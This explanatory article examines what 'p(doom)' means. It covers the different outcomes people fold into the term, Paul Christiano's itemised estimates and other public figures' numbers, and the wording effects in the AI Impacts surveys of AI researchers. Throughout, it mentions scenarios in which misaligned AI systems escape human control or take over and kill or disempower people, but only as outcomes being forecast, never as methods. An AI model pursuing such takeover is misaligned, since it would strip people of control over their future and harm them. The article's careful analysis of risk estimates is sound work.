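# What "doom" means in estimates of AI catastrophe

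## What a probability of AI catastrophe has to specify

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal term for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will lead to a terrible outcome. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of a defined event A, but people who use p(doom) share no definition of "doom". Depending on the speaker, it may mean the death of every human being, the permanent loss of human control over the future, the collapse of civilisation, or something less definite.

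The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" was about end-of-the-world predictions in general, not AI specifically. In May 2009 the programmer Tim Tyler, commenting on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk, wondered why people kept overestimating p(doom). He cited the astronomer Martin Rees and his book *Our Final Century* as an example, and suspected attention-seeking. For years the term stayed among forum members and AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and two pioneers of the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI. That December, Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) reported that people across the tech world were asking one another for their p(doom).

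The term reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an esoteric debate that had suddenly reached lawmakers, investors and millions of other people. The explainers that followed disagreed on what the term meant. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A week later, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defined doom only as human extinction. Shendruk also paraphrased Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which brings the deadline forward by about six years.

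Lists of well-known people's estimates mix different outcomes, time frames and assumptions, so ranking the figures does not show who is most worried. Axios set Hinton's figure for human extinction next to a figure from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly". Longer lists combine an estimate of extinction by 2100 that accounts for expected human intervention, an estimate of extinction within ten years, and an estimate that assumes someone has built superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

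### Five things to fix

The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalled the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure and set a deadline. A forecast of AI catastrophe has to specify more than that. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed four readings of "p(doom)" that differ only in their deadline or starting assumption, and guessed that there were about ten more. Two estimates are comparable once they match on five points.

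1. The outcome. In a LessWrong thread, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one commenter complained that the term is ambiguous between AI takeover, human extinction, extinction that follows from a takeover, and the loss of all value in the future, and thought the numbers for these "pretty different".

2. The cause. Most people mean AI, but a commenter on King's essay asked where the risks from everything else had gone. King conceded the point: one person might report a high figure because of bioterrorism, and a listener might take it for a figure about AI. Within AI there is a further choice, since the usual scenarios include both people who use AI as a weapon and AI systems that escape human control.

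3. The time horizon, meaning the period within which the event must happen to count. Someone who thinks that current language models will never reach human-level AI, but that whatever does reach it will be hard to control, can give a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay offered exactly this case.

4. The condition, or the human response that the speaker assumes. A conditional estimate takes something else as given, such as the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose a person puts the risk at 20% if superintelligence arrives this century, thinks its arrival 50% likely, and sees no risk otherwise. Their overall figure is then 0.5 × 20%, or 10%, and either number might go into a newspaper as their p(doom). Assumptions about human effort work in a similar way: a forecast that expects governments and companies to react to danger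 will usually come out lower than one that supposes they carry on as now.

5. The kind of quantity. A probability says how likely an event is. An expected loss multiplies the probability of each outcome by how much that outcome would cost. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, moves from one to the other in a sentence. Cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% (he means a tenth of a percentage point) would save more than eight million lives in expectation, which is a thousandth of a world population of over eight billion. The two kinds of number come apart when outcomes differ in severity. A 20% chance of losing everything and a 40% chance of losing half both give an expected loss of 20%.

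Some of this takes little effort to specify. Before using the word "x-risk", Gowers tells readers that in his post it will mean extinction by AI, not extinction in general.

### Which outcomes contain which

Extinction means no humans are left. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It includes extinction and also disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their collective future. A mass-death catastrophe kills a stated share of humanity within a stated period, for example more than 10% within five years. In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world, whether or not anyone dies.

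On these definitions, every extinction is an existential catastrophe, but mass-death catastrophes and existential catastrophes only partly overlap. A pandemic that killed a billion people, after which the world recovered, would be a mass-death catastrophe but not an existential one. Permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Extinction could also occur without a mass-death catastrophe, because the human population could dwindle to nothing over several centuries of low birth rates without a great wave of deaths in any five-year period.

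A simple rule of probability helps check whether a set of estimates is consistent. If every case of event A is also a case of event B, then A cannot be more probable than B. So a person's probability of extinction cannot coherently exceed their probability of existential catastrophe, as defined above, when the cause, deadline and assumptions are the same. Likewise, doom by 2030 cannot be more probable than doom by 2100, and extinction through AI cannot be more probable than extinction from any cause. The rule doesn't determine whether mass-death catastrophe or existential catastrophe is more probable, because neither includes every case of the other. It also doesn't determine whether a conditional estimate should be higher or lower than an unconditional one, because a condition changes the set of futures under consideration, not the event.

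Take two invented people, Mara and Joel, who have talked for a whole evening and now agree completely about what AI might do this century. They divide the possibilities into five that cannot happen together:

| What happens because of AI, by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies within five years | 5% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, and the survivors permanently lose control of their future | 10% |
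| Few or no people die, but humans permanently lose control of their future | 25% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, but humanity keeps control and recovers | 8% |
| None of these | 52% |

A journalist asks each of them for a p(doom). Mara takes "doom" to mean extinction and answers 5%. Joel takes it to mean existential catastrophe, adds up the first three rows and answers 40%. The article presents Mara as an optimist and Joel as a pessimist. A friend who shared their beliefs but took "doom" to mean mass death would add the first, second and fourth rows and answer 23%.

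The reverse mistake, taking different predictions for agreement, may do more harm because nobody notices it. *Taboo P(doom)*, another forum post, points out that two people can report the same figure while one is thinking of humans killed for the atoms in their bodies and the other of a slow disempowerment in which everybody lives well. Their figures match by coincidence, and the two dangers probably call for different precautions.

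### What makes a catastrophe existential

Joel's answer depends on existential risk, the hardest of these concepts. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm has to be permanent, so Bostrom classed a conventional world war or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as a horrible but endurable risk, from which humanity could eventually recover. Toby Ord's later definition, which *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes from his book *The Precipice*, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

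The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sorted the possible definitions into four approaches.

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with extinction. Greaves refines this to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She includes "premature" because the universe will eventually end human life whatever anyone does. She refers to intelligent, sentient life rather than "the human species" because she thinks a future where humans give way to successors just as capable of well-being need not be a disaster. This complicates the rule about containment, because some human extinctions would then not count as existential catastrophes. Someone who expects AI to replace humanity, and expects the replacements to flourish, could consistently give human extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe.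 Greaves's main objection to the extinction approach is that it leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war after which the survivors never rise above subsistence, or a totalitarian regime that rules the world permanently.

A broader approach counts any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Whether an event qualifies depends on what actually follows, so nobody can be sure at the time whether an existential catastrophe has occurred. This approach also has the strange implication that helping a pedestrian across a road would be an existential catastrophe if, through a chain of accidents, it led to a permanent world dictatorship a century later.

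The next approach avoids that by using expected value, the average of the possible futures' values weighted by their probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed a definition of this type. In Greaves's version an event C counts if

$$E[V, p] - E[V, p_C] > \alpha \, (E[V, p] - E[V, p_X]),$$

where V is the value of the future, p is the set of probabilities that the present evidence supports, p_C is what those probabilities become on the supposition that C happens, and p_X is the same for immediate but painless extinction. The left side is the expected value lost through C. The bracket on the right is the loss from extinction, and α is the fraction of it that C must reach. Greaves suggests 90% for α but would find 50% reasonable too. That latitude matters. Set the present expected value at 100 and the value after extinction at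 0, and suppose that a bloodless AI takeover would leave 30. The loss is 70, enough for an existential catastrophe if α is 50% and too little if α is 90%.

Greaves also specifies what she means by "on the supposition that". She asks what would follow if an event were to happen with its causes left as they were, rather than what we should expect after learning that it had happened. The difference matters if, for example, a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make itself permanent and the public later finds out. The news would drastically lower everyone's expectations for the future, so simply updating on it would make the discovery look like the catastrophe. Under Greaves's reading, the discovery makes nothing worse, and the takeover is the catastrophe.

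The remaining approach, taken by Bostrom and Ord, defines existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential. Greaves considers three readings of "potential". If it means the best future still possible, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow destroys none of it, which seems wrong. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the definition excludes scenarios where the worry is that humanity won't act that well. The only reading left is expected value again, so she prefers to use that term explicitly. She defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently removes a large fraction of humanity's expected value.

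The definition covers what people fear, but it also brings values into the forecast, which makes probabilities harder to compare. Two people who agree about every row of Mara and Joel's table may still disagree over whether the third row, with few deaths and perhaps comfortable lives, involves enough loss to meet the definition.

In a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, readers picked the mildest scenario they would still call doom from a list ordered from worst to mildest. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment. That is surprising on a forum where many readers know Ord's definition, but it is weak evidence. The respondents chose to take part, and even a random sample of 21 with this result would be compatible with a true share from about 60% to about 90%. The options were also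 skewed, because no option described a bloodless takeover that left people miserable. In both scenarios where AI takes control without bloodshed, human welfare rises rapidly.

The same poll asked for probabilities assuming that human-level AI arrives. The median (middle) answer was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life, from 12 responses, and 15% for disempowerment without mass loss of life, from even fewer. These outcomes exclude each other, so a respondent who gave both median answers would have a p(doom) of 15% if "doom" excludes disempowerment and 30% if it includes it. Many surveys also report the mean (average), which a few extreme answers can change a lot. If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%.

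Mara and Joel heard the same words but answered about different events, so none of these gaps is a framing effect. In a framing effect, people are asked about the same thing, but the way the question is asked changes their answers.

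## How one researcher's answer changes with the outcome

The researcher Paul Christiano has published answers about as far apart as those of the invented Mara and Joel, all based on one set of beliefs and with the arithmetic included. Christiano led the language model alignment team at OpenAI until 2021. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory.

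On the Bankless podcast in April 2023, Christiano gave different probabilities for two outcomes. *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) quoted both: up to a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level, and maybe a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. Other accounts reported only one of the numbers. *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, which Hoffman wrote for Bankless subscribers, gave a 10–20% chance that misaligned AI leads to a catastrophe for the human race. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the 50% in the headline and explained it as the chance of "the doom of humankind".

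On 27 April, Christiano published a short clarification of his views on "doom", largely because he had seen people misinterpret what he said on the podcast. Bove's article appeared six days later but used only the podcast figures.

### Three totals and their parts

People often ask Christiano how likely a really bad outcome from AI is, and he answers several versions of the question. He distinguishes between dying and having a bad future, because AI systems might take over without killing everyone. He also distinguishes between dying from AI and dying soon after it arrives, because AI might speed up change so much that something else, such as a more destructive war, kills people a few years later. Christiano wouldn't call those deaths "from AI", but he doubts that the distinction would comfort many people.

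In his estimates, "powerful AI" means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

- AI takeover: 22%
  - Humans build AI systems that take over: 15%
  - The AI that humans build doesn't take over, but it builds smarter AI, and a takeover follows some day: 7%
- Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%
  - Through an AI takeover: 11%
  - For other reasons, such as war or terrorism: 9%
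- Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%
  - AI takeover, as above: 22%
  - Additional probability of extinction: 9%
  - Some other failure during a period of very fast change, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments: 15%

The 22% for takeover already includes the 11% for takeovers that kill most people, so Christiano adds only the remaining 9 points of the 20%, plus the 15%, to get 46%. Adding the full 20% would give 57% and count those takeovers twice.

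So his p(doom) is 20% if doom means that most people die, 22% if it means AI takeover, and 46% if it means an irreversibly ruined future. Counting takeovers and mass deaths but not human-made dystopias would give 31%. These figures roughly match the ones from the podcast. The "50-50 chance of doom" is close to the 46%, and the estimate for a takeover with many or most people dead corresponds to the 11%, which is near the bottom of the range he had given.

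At least one reader who knew the subject had been comparing the wrong things. This commenter put the chance of an irreversibly ruined future at 80–90%, had thought that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, and concluded that the two of them were not as far apart as it had seemed. Another commenter offered rough figures of 24% for takeover and 31% for doom. On takeover that is almost exactly Christiano's view. The gap in their doom figures comes from catastrophes without a takeover, to which Christiano gives 24 percentage points and the commenter 7, on the grounds that the world is robust and hard to derail by accident. (The commenter also set aside a third of the probability for futures that fit none of the categories, so the comparison is loose.)

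Christiano says that only his 15% estimate for takeover by human-built systems has much to do with his job. He wouldn't recommend that anyone defer even to that number, and he describes himself as someone who has thought about everything else a bit in passing. About two thirds of the 46% total therefore comes from guesses outside his field. That total is also the one closest to the number in the headlines.

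### What stays ambiguous

The post is more careful than almost any other public statement of a p(doom), but readers still found gaps in it. One asked whether "dying" meant literally everyone, and how to count an outcome in which AI left too few people alive for the species to continue. Christiano replied that by "most humans" he meant more than half. He added that his 20% was fairly close to his estimate of the expected fraction of humans killed, which is an expected loss rather than a probability.

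The probability of extinction can differ even when the chance that more than half of humanity dies and the expected fraction killed are the same. Suppose there is a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance that nobody does. The chance that more than half die is 20%, and so is the expected fraction killed. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that four fifths of humanity dies and an 80% chance that one person in twenty does. The chance that more than half die is still 20%, and the expected fraction killed is still 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. But the probability of extinction is 20% in the first case and zero in the second.

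Christiano's list uses the 9% in two different senses. It is first the chance that most humans die for reasons other than a takeover, but in the 46% it is counted as "additional extinction probability". When a reader raised this, Christiano said he had implicitly treated the two as very similar, had been imprecise, and wasn't sure exactly what his view was. The difference matters because the survivors of a terrible war might rebuild. If a third of that 9% came from wars from which humanity recovered, the total for a ruined future would fall from 46% to 43%. That change is small, but it could be large for someone who expected many such wars.

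Christiano limits the 20% and the 46% to the ten years after powerful AI arrives, but not the 22% for takeover, which includes a takeover "some day further down the line". When asked about this, he said that almost all of his takeover probability lay within the ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to separate earlier takeovers from later ones. None of the totals can be turned into a forecast for 2040 or 2050 without also guessing when powerful AI will arrive.

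This undermines a calculation that the list invites. If takeover has a probability of 22%, and takeover with mass death 11%, then most people seem to die in exactly half of all takeovers. One comment in the thread uses the figures in just this way. But the 11% is a part of the 20%, so it covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% covers takeovers whatever happens afterwards. A takeover in the eighth year might kill most people in the fifteenth. If x is the probability of a takeover that kills most people only after the ten years are up, then

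$$P(\text{most humans die} \mid \text{takeover}) = \frac{11\% + x}{22\%}.$$

The answer is 50% if x is zero and 14/22, or about 64%, if x is 3%, an example from another comment. Christiano never gave a value for x, so his figures only show that the answer is at least 50%.

Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", meaning that even the first digit is unreliable. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% on another, usually without any new evidence. That twofold variation is much larger than the difference between his 20% for mass death and his 22% for takeover, but smaller than the difference between 11% and 46%. However his estimates vary, the probability of a ruined future can't be lower than the probability of takeover, because ruined futures include takeovers.

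Christiano's numbers are best guesses and don't come from a model. He has already factored in the efforts people will make to prevent disaster. Without those efforts, his figure for takeover by human-built systems would be around 50%.

### The same person in 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and published new figures. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

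Christiano also gave 15% in 2023 for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, but that figure had no deadline, and the 2026 figure has one three years away. The matching numbers therefore don't show that his view stayed the same. His current estimate for loss of control over the whole century must be at least 15%, and it is presumably a good deal higher.

Two months later there were more numbers. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported on a lecture in Toronto on 10 November, where Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That is a ranking of causes, and it doesn't require a probability above 50%: if no other single cause had more than a 20% chance of killing someone, 25% would be enough. He did give percentages as well, for several different events:

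- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported his figure for a takeover.
- Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quoted "maybe 20 percent" for the chance that within a year misaligned AI stops people going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage.
- Wilkins also quoted "something like a coin flip" for a takeover if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can.

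The 10% and the 20% are consistent because the 20% covers a broader event. Collateral damage can ruin somebody's life without any AI system coming to govern the world.

News coverage changed the meaning of the coin flip, as it had with the 50% figure from 2023. Wilkins opens the article by suggesting that the odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so" may be a coin toss at best. In the quotation further down, the coin flip applies only to the fastest path and has no one-year deadline. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives it a three-year period and keeps the condition that AI labs fail to take proactive steps.

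It is harder to tell whether Christiano grew more worried between September, when he gave 4% for the coming year, and November, when he gave 10%. He may have seen something new, though when he called the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months "extremely alarming" at the lecture, most of that period came before the September figure. He may not mean quite the same thing by "loss of control" and "takeover". The change may also be the daily drift he described in 2023, since 10% is two and a half times 4%, and that factor is not much larger than the one in his own example.

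### Other people's outcomes

Few public figures have broken down their estimates as Christiano has, but some of the others are on record with wording that shows which event they had in mind.

Evan Hubinger's estimate is among the clearest because it specifies an outcome, a cause and a period. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes it from the original post. The figure, ">10%", is a lower limit, so someone who believed the chance was 40% could truthfully have written it. The same week, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate" of the chance that humanity dies out, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Hinton was responding to a figure with a ten-year limit, but the quotation doesn't include it.

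On the podcast Doom Debates in August 2025, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put p(doom) at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. That leaves at most 3 percentage points for extinction after 2050 and for every kind of doom that people survive. A commenter on Christiano's post calculated that extinction by 2050 made up at least 75% of Buterin's p(doom), and thought this share much too high. The commenter argued that Christiano's figures imply a share of less than 43% (20% divided by 46%). The contrast is probably real, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Christiano's 20% covers the death of more than half of humanity within ten years of powerful AI, while Buterin's 9% covers extinction by 2050. If powerful AI arrived in 2030 and humanity died out in 2045, that would count toward Buterin's figure but might not count toward Christiano's.

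Buterin's separate figures also make it hard to say whether he has become more pessimistic. In a 2024 interview, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked him about "a terrible outcome from AI, like extinction". He put the chance at 8% or 9%, slightly down from about 10% the year before, partly because AI progress had felt slower to him than many people expected. By 2025 his estimate had barely moved if the question meant extinction, but had risen by about a third or a half if it meant doom in general.

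Dario Amodei describes the outcome more vaguely than anyone else in the group. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that when asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for anything in between, so the two phrases can't be taken literally. Journalists supplied more specific outcomes. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, and TechRadar, in *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, wrote of a "society-ending disaster".

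Two years earlier, Fortune (2023) quoted Amodei's guess of "maybe 10% or 20%" that this "will go wrong". Going wrong is, if anything, a broader event than going really, really badly, so on a literal reading he has become more worried. But he may equally have chosen a different phrase and a different round number without changing his view.

| Person | Outcome as stated | Period | Figure | Date and source |
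|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% | September 2026, Outlook India |
| Hinton | Human extinction | None in the quotation | 10% "not unreasonable" | September 2026, Semafor |
| Buterin | Extinction | By 2050 | At least 9% | August 2025, Doom Debates |
| Buterin | "Doom" | None | About 12% | August 2025, Doom Debates |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | September 2025, Axios |
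| Amodei | This "will go wrong" | None | 10% or 20% | July 2023, Fortune |

The best match in the table is between Hubinger's figure and Buterin's for extinction. Their deadlines are about fourteen years apart, but extinction by 2036 is also extinction by 2050, so Hubinger's probability for 2050 must also be over 10%. Buterin's is at least 9%, so the two men may agree. Hinton's 10% is also comparable if he accepted Hubinger's ten-year limit. Christiano's 20% from 2023 is only an upper limit on his probability of extinction, because it is for the death of over half of humanity, and extinction can't be more likely than that in the same period. Amodei's 25% is the largest number in the table, but it can't be ranked against the others. Someone could give that figure while thinking extinction less likely than Hubinger does and a permanent dictatorship more likely.

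Very low estimates are just as ambiguous. One LessWrong author understood the AI researcher Joshua Achiam to put the chance that misaligned AI kills all humans by 2032 at around one in a million, and asked which of four beliefs explained the estimate: that human-level AI won't exist by then, that it will exist but the much more capable systems needed for a takeover won't, that misalignment won't be that bad, or that a takeover is plausible but would leave some people alive. The author thought a successful takeover would probably not kill literally everyone but was very likely to kill billions, and so preferred to ask how likely a "violent misaligned AI takeover", in which many people die or come to harm, would be if human-level AI arrives by 2032.

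## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

Christiano, Buterin and Amodei were answering different questions, which may explain some of the difference between their figures. A survey can avoid this problem by asking everyone the same question, and it can measure how much the wording matters by giving different versions to randomly chosen groups. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, does both in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

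The newest results, from the 2024 survey, appear in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose title sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But papers from 2025 and 2026 still quote the 2023 survey, in which AI Impacts first tried three versions of its question about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 answers in a preprint. The peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published under the same title in October 2025, also covers the 2022 survey.

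For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, did not mention risk, and offered $50 for taking part. Of those the emails reached, 2,778 people (15%) responded. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences and a response rate of 17%. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions have stayed the same since 2016, so the answers can be compared across years.

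### Four wordings

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered two questions about catastrophe. For one, they were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They then divided 100% among five outcomes for its overall long-run impact on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

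The other question came at the end of the survey in one of three versions. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the broadest version, the cause was "future AI advances" and there was no deadline. Another version narrowed the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The last kept the broad cause and added "within the next 100 years". Respondents were randomly assigned a version, with about half getting the broadest and about a quarter getting each of the others.

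| Outcome and cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

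The mean was 1.8 percentage points lower with the deadline, roughly as expected, although two random groups of this size could differ by that much by chance. The other rows are harder to explain.

### A part that came out larger than the whole

Human extinction from losing control of advanced AI is one form of human extinction caused by AI advances, so the outcome in the loss-of-control version can't be more likely than the outcome in the broadest version. Yet respondents gave higher probabilities for the loss-of-control version, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the broadest version.

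Luck is an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues give standard deviations of 23 points for the broad version and 26 for the narrow one, which makes the standard error of the difference between the means

$$\sqrt{\frac{23^2}{1321} + \frac{26^2}{661}} \approx 1.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The difference is 3.2 points. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would turn up in fewer than one in a hundred random splits. The 2022 survey had much smaller groups (149 and 162 people) but found the same order, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

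The doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small difference in responses can move the median from one round number to the next. In the broad version, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, and the median was 5%. In the narrow version, 51% did, and the median was 10%.

Because respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question, it's reasonable to conclude that the wording raised the answers. We can only guess why, but one possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. The gap would then be a framing effect, because losing control of a machine is easier to picture than the abstract "AI advances."

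But respondents may not have read the narrow version as part of the broad one. The narrow version can be read as a conditional question about how likely it is that, if humans can't control advanced AI, this leads to extinction or disempowerment. That probability can be higher than the unconditional one without inconsistency. Some respondents may also have taken "AI advances" to mean the research itself and left out disasters they would have blamed on bad management. Nobody saw both versions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Telling these explanations apart would require asking respondents how they understood the words. AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud while it was drafting questions, but the published results don't include what they said about these two.

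### The lowest mean where a high one was due

The mean answer to the question about "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, compared with 14.4% to 19.4% for the other questions. On the face of it, this question should have had the highest mean, because respondents had to assume that machines outperform people at everything, and "extremely bad" is a broader category than extinction or permanent disempowerment.

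A conditional probability can be lower than an unconditional one, but it's difficult to see how it could be so much lower here. Suppose researchers think high-level machine intelligence is 80% likely to exist some day, and that the chance of catastrophe if it does is 9%. That contributes 0.8 × 9%, or 7.2%, to the overall probability. For the overall probability to be 16.2%, the remaining 20% of futures would have to contribute 9 percentage points, which means a 45% chance of catastrophe if AI never reaches that level. Hardly anyone believes that catastrophe would be five times as likely with weaker AI.

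The question format may explain the difference. Someone who gets a single question about extinction can write 50% to mean they don't know. Someone who has to divide 100% among five outcomes has to consider the other four, and 50% is a lot to put on the worst. The distribution of answers fits this explanation. The median is 5% in both formats, so the difference is among people with high answers. About a quarter of respondents said 19% or more on the broadest extinction question, while only about a tenth put 25% or more on the worst outcome in the five-outcome question.

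The 2022 results count against this explanation. The format was the same, but the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 14%, less than 2 points below the 15.7% for the broad extinction question. In 2023 the gap was about 7 points. Sampling error in a group of 149 people could account for some of that increase, but probably not all. If the format lowers answers, its effect was much stronger in 2023, and nobody has explained why.

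The extinction questions also ask whether something happens, while the five-outcome question asks how good or bad things are overall. A respondent who expects humans to lose control permanently but live well could call that outcome "on balance bad", or even good, and then count it as "severe disempowerment" at the end of the survey. This would lower the figure for "extremely bad" outcomes even without a framing effect.

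Random assignment can't help here, because everyone got the five-outcome question. It differs from the extinction questions in its assumption, outcome, format and place in the survey, and any of these could have affected the answers. A cleaner experiment would keep the wording the same and randomly vary only the format. Without such an experiment, researchers could compare each person's two answers. AI Impacts has released the anonymised data. In December 2024, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduced Tom Adamczewski's open-source code for analysing it.

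Whether researchers appear to have become less worried between 2022 and 2023 depends on the question. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. But the mean answer to the broad extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

### Five per cent of what?

In October 2025, Grace answered the survey's critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Its central claim is that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to "extinction or similar" from advanced AI on all four questions. That is correct as a statement about medians, and it was also true in 2016 and 2022.

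Some of the median's stability comes from rounding. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. The 20% who answered at least 5% but less than 10%, presumably most of them exactly 5%, run from about the 42nd to the 62nd percentile. Opinion could therefore shift noticeably in either direction and the median would still fall within this group. Rounding doesn't stabilize the mean in this way, and the mean more than doubles between the question where it is lowest and the one where it is highest.

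A larger problem is that none of the four questions is about extinction alone. Three of them add "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the other gives extinction only as an example. A respondent who puts 5% on extinction and nothing on disempowerment gives the same answer as one who puts 0.1% on extinction and 4.9% on disempowerment. Even if the answers to all four questions matched, they wouldn't show how much of the probability was for extinction.

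AI Impacts concedes this. It chose the broader wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people remain alive. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction. Grace sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote in other risks and, in her experience, AI researchers more often worry about outcomes other than extinction. She adds that the two words may bring different causes to mind, so shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

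Both statements can be true, as long as the robust finding is about the combined outcome. The survey gives only an upper limit for extinction alone. If the median for extinction and disempowerment combined is 5%, the median for extinction is at most 5%, but it could be 4% or 0.1%. Because the medians are so close, Grace and colleagues suggested that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or disempowerment. Even if that's right, it doesn't show how respondents divided the probability between the two.

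Retellings usually drop the qualification. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on researchers seeing a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Academic papers shorten the question as well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 14.4% mean as "extinction risk within 100 years", then lists individuals' estimates beneath it, including Christiano's 46%, which was for an irreversibly ruined future. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more careful, citing the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and keeping the condition that AI can outperform humans on all tasks. The journalists' wording is partly understandable, because the survey paper itself puts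 its results under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?"

### Who answered, and who didn't

Scientific American also collected objections from AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to questions in which respondents must assume high-level machine intelligence, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. The results don't fit that objection very well, since the question with the assumption has the lowest mean of the four.

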